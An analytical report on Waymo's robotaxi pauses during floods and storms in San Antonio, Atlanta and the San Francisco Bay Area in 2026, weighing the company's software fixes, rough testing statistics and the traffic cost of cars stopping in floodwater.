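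The difference may be partly because flooded lanes are harder for the cars to handle than closed ones. Cones, barriers and signs mark a closed lane, and a car that recognises them can keep out. A flooded lane has no such markings, so the car has to determine whether it can cross. That is a good reason for the work to take longer, but the company could still say what it is trying to make the cars do.

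A published remedy also does not prove that the problem is solved. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after a series of incidents. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that in one of them, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone. The article does not say when this happened, so it may have been before the software changed. If it was afterwards, the remedy that Waymo described in July was not enough.

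### Riders return to San Antonio

Waymo was carrying passengers in San Antonio again by 17 September, 150 days after the flood. *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026) reported the return in the San Antonio Current that day, and CultureMap San Antonio published its own report the next day. Both outlets described a service that was already running, so the first ride may have taken place slightly earlier.

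Waymo had a few dozen cars in the city, about as many as at the service's launch in February, when the company had spoken of growing to hundreds. New customers had to download the company's app and join a waiting list. CultureMap San Antonio reported that the cars had been driving themselves around the city without customers for "a few weeks", but local reporters had described similar driving in May. Waymo may have stopped and restarted these tests over the summer, or "a few weeks" may refer only to the last stage before reopening.

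Waymo said it had adjusted its alerts to respond quickly to changing conditions such as heavy rain, and had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's navigation in response. The change to the alerts improves the method behind the interim remedy, since faster alerts should keep cars away from more floods. It also addresses the weakness that Waymo had blamed in Atlanta, provided the alerts draw on live rainfall data or reports from the cars and not only on official warnings.

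Better detection does not by itself correct the failure of 20 April, because by Waymo's account the car detected the water and kept going. If the fault lay in the rule for choosing between slowing and stopping, Waymo had to change that rule too. "Adjusting navigation" could mean that the car now stops and turns around, or only that it plans routes around floods it already knows about. Such planning would not have helped the car in Atlanta if no one knew that the street was flooded.

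The company published no test results with these changes. It did not say how many flooded roads cars with the new software had encountered, how often they had stopped, or how much rain now triggers an alert. Bonelli, the Waymo spokesman, said safety was the company's "highest priority".

Some simple statistics show how much testing would be needed. If a car meets *n* floods and stops correctly at every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

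highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of floods met without a failure

After 10 successful stops, the cars might still drive into as many as about one flood in four, though this estimate is rough because the sample is so small. To show that they drive into fewer than 2% of floods, Waymo would need about 150 successful stops in a row. A few dozen cars in one city could hardly encounter that many real floods in a few weeks. Waymo could also use other evidence, such as recordings from its whole fleet, simulated floods or staged water on a closed track, but it has not said which it used or what it found.

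Riders in San Antonio therefore had to trust that the software had improved. The 150-day closure is some evidence that Waymo took the local risk seriously, particularly as it had reopened quickly in Atlanta, but it is not evidence that the new software works.

### San Francisco, 18 November

On Wednesday 18 November, a line of storms crossed the Bay Area during the morning commute and flooded streets in several parts of San Francisco. Planes bound for San Francisco International Airport had to wait on the ground until noon. Barmann wrote that the water reached about three feet in a flood-prone part of the Mission District. Waymo had much more time to prepare than in Atlanta. Company officials said they had tracked the storm for hours in advance and scaled back operations before stopping the service, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods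 Streets* (2026).

Some of the cars still on the road stopped or stalled. At about 10:20 a.m. one stopped at Oak and Cole streets, beside a strip of parkland called the Panhandle, and blocked traffic. Other Waymos stalled on Oak Street that morning. At about the same time Edward Frazer, a passenger, posted that he had spent an hour and a half trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay, a trip across the eastern side of the city. His car had pulled over more than 10 times.

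Waymo suspended the service throughout San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay shortly after 11 a.m. It told riders in its app that the service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast is clear". The service was still closed at 3 p.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of incidents involving commercial robots. It stayed closed for the rest of the day.

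Reducing the fleet may have prevented some incidents, but it is unclear how long before the full pause Waymo did this. The pause came about 40 minutes after the blockage on Oak Street. Frazer's post suggests that his car had been struggling since about 9 a.m., so Waymo may have had two hours of evidence from its own fleet that the streets were becoming impassable.

### Whether the cars stopped or drove in

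In *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, Campbell (2026) described several robotaxis that caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. "Stuck" can mean that a car stopped safely on the dry side of a flood or that water disabled it. The published accounts make clear which of these happened for some of the cars but not for others.

| Car | What it did | Whether it entered the water |
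|---|---|---|
| Oak and Cole streets | Stopped in front of water spouting from manholes | Probably not, or only its shallow edge |
| Frazer's car, apparently on Townsend Street | Stopped with water collecting in front of it | Probably not |
| Other cars on Oak Street | Stalled | Unknown |
| Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street | Became disabled | Unknown |

The evidence is best for the car at Oak and Cole. Barmann described it as being in front of the spouting water. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, wrote that it was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes, so there may have been water around its tyres. Either way, it did not drive on into deeper water as the San Antonio car had.

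The Machine Record lists the car at Bayshore Boulevard as disabled but gives no cause. It is reasonable to suspect deep water, because at about 10:35 a.m. firefighters had to rescue two people from cars in floodwater where Bayshore meets Alemany Boulevard. But a fault or a lost connection could also have disabled the car, and the register's general label for the case, "property damage", does not specify what was damaged. If the car drove into a flood, the new software failed at least once that morning.

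The stop on Oak Street is also weaker evidence for the new software than it might appear. Waymo had said the defect affected only higher-speed roads, and had claimed as early as December 2025 that its cars stop before deep water and turn around. A car that stops on a city street during a traffic jam may only be doing what Waymo said its cars could already do. A fairer test would be a Waymo meeting a flood on an open 40 mph road at night, but no published account describes one since the update.

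### The cost of stopping in traffic

The car on Oak Street may have stopped for water that other drivers were getting through. Barmann described its lane as one of the only passable ones, and Daniel complained that the hazard was getting worse. The car's caution may still have been justified, because water under enough pressure to spout from a manhole can also lift the cover, and a driver cannot see an open hole under muddy water.

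A rough calculation shows how much such a stop might cost other people. When a blockage creates a queue that grows and shrinks steadily, the total delay is:

total delay = ½ × longest queue × time the queue lasts

Suppose 900 cars an hour arrive at a flooded street with two passable lanes, each able to carry 600 cars an hour. If a robotaxi blocks one lane for 30 minutes, 300 more cars an hour arrive than can get through, and the queue reaches 150 cars. After the robotaxi leaves, the queue takes another 30 minutes to clear. The total delay is ½ × 150 × 1 hour, or 75 hours, an average of five minutes for each of the 900 drivers who arrive during that hour.

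Those figures are invented and only give a sense of scale. Five minutes each is a nuisance, but a reasonable delay if it keeps a passenger out of a current. The delay is harder to justify if many cars stop at once or an ambulance is in the queue. A fleet is also more likely than human drivers to make the same choice on several streets at once, because every car runs the same software. Barmann noted that Waymos had already worsened traffic in San Francisco during a power failure in December 2025 and again on the Fourth of July.

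The best way to limit the disruption from a stopped car is to move it soon afterwards. A human driver who decides against a flooded lane will usually reverse, turn round or let others past. The Waymo on Oak Street could not find a way out, and Frazer's car kept pulling over and starting again. Frazer, who said he had taken about 500 Waymo rides, could no longer connect to the company's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling. Rider support may be a separate team from the remote agents who advise the cars, but his experience suggests that the company's staffing could not keep up on a day when many cars needed help at once.

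### The pause of 23 November

Waymo acted sooner the following week, announcing on Sunday 22 November that it would stop carrying riders throughout the Bay Area at 4 a.m. on Monday. It cited forecasts of severe storms, public safety advisories and "king tides", the highest tides of the year, which can flood low-lying streets near the bay even without rain. The tides were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, and other officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and Lurie thanked the company for its decision.

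The pauses of 2026 therefore fall into two groups:

| Start of pause | Area | Main reason | Cars already in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | San Antonio | Flooding | Yes |
| 21 May | Atlanta | Flooding | Yes |
| By 22 May | Austin, Dallas and Houston | Forecast storms | None reported |
| 18 November | Bay Area | Flooding | Yes |
| 23 November | Bay Area | Forecast storms and high tides | None reported |

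Waymo had learned to stop early when forecasters gave it a day or more of notice. On 23 November, officials were also telling people to stay at home. But on Wednesday the 18th, the company had hours of notice and still waited until its cars were blocking traffic, so the November storms do not show a steady improvement. That experience probably made the decision on Sunday easier.

Pausing service early is safe, but it makes the service least available when many people would rather not drive themselves. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, had called the May pauses responsible in the short term. He also told Transport Topics that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". A company can reopen after each storm without solving that problem. The more it relies on pauses, the fewer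 floods its cars encounter, so there is less evidence of whether they now stop for floodwater.

The pause began on 23 November, just before Thanksgiving, one of the busiest travel periods of the year. Waymo gave no date for resuming service. Barmann (2026) reported that day in *Monday Morning Headlines* that, according to Lurie, the pause would continue indefinitely.
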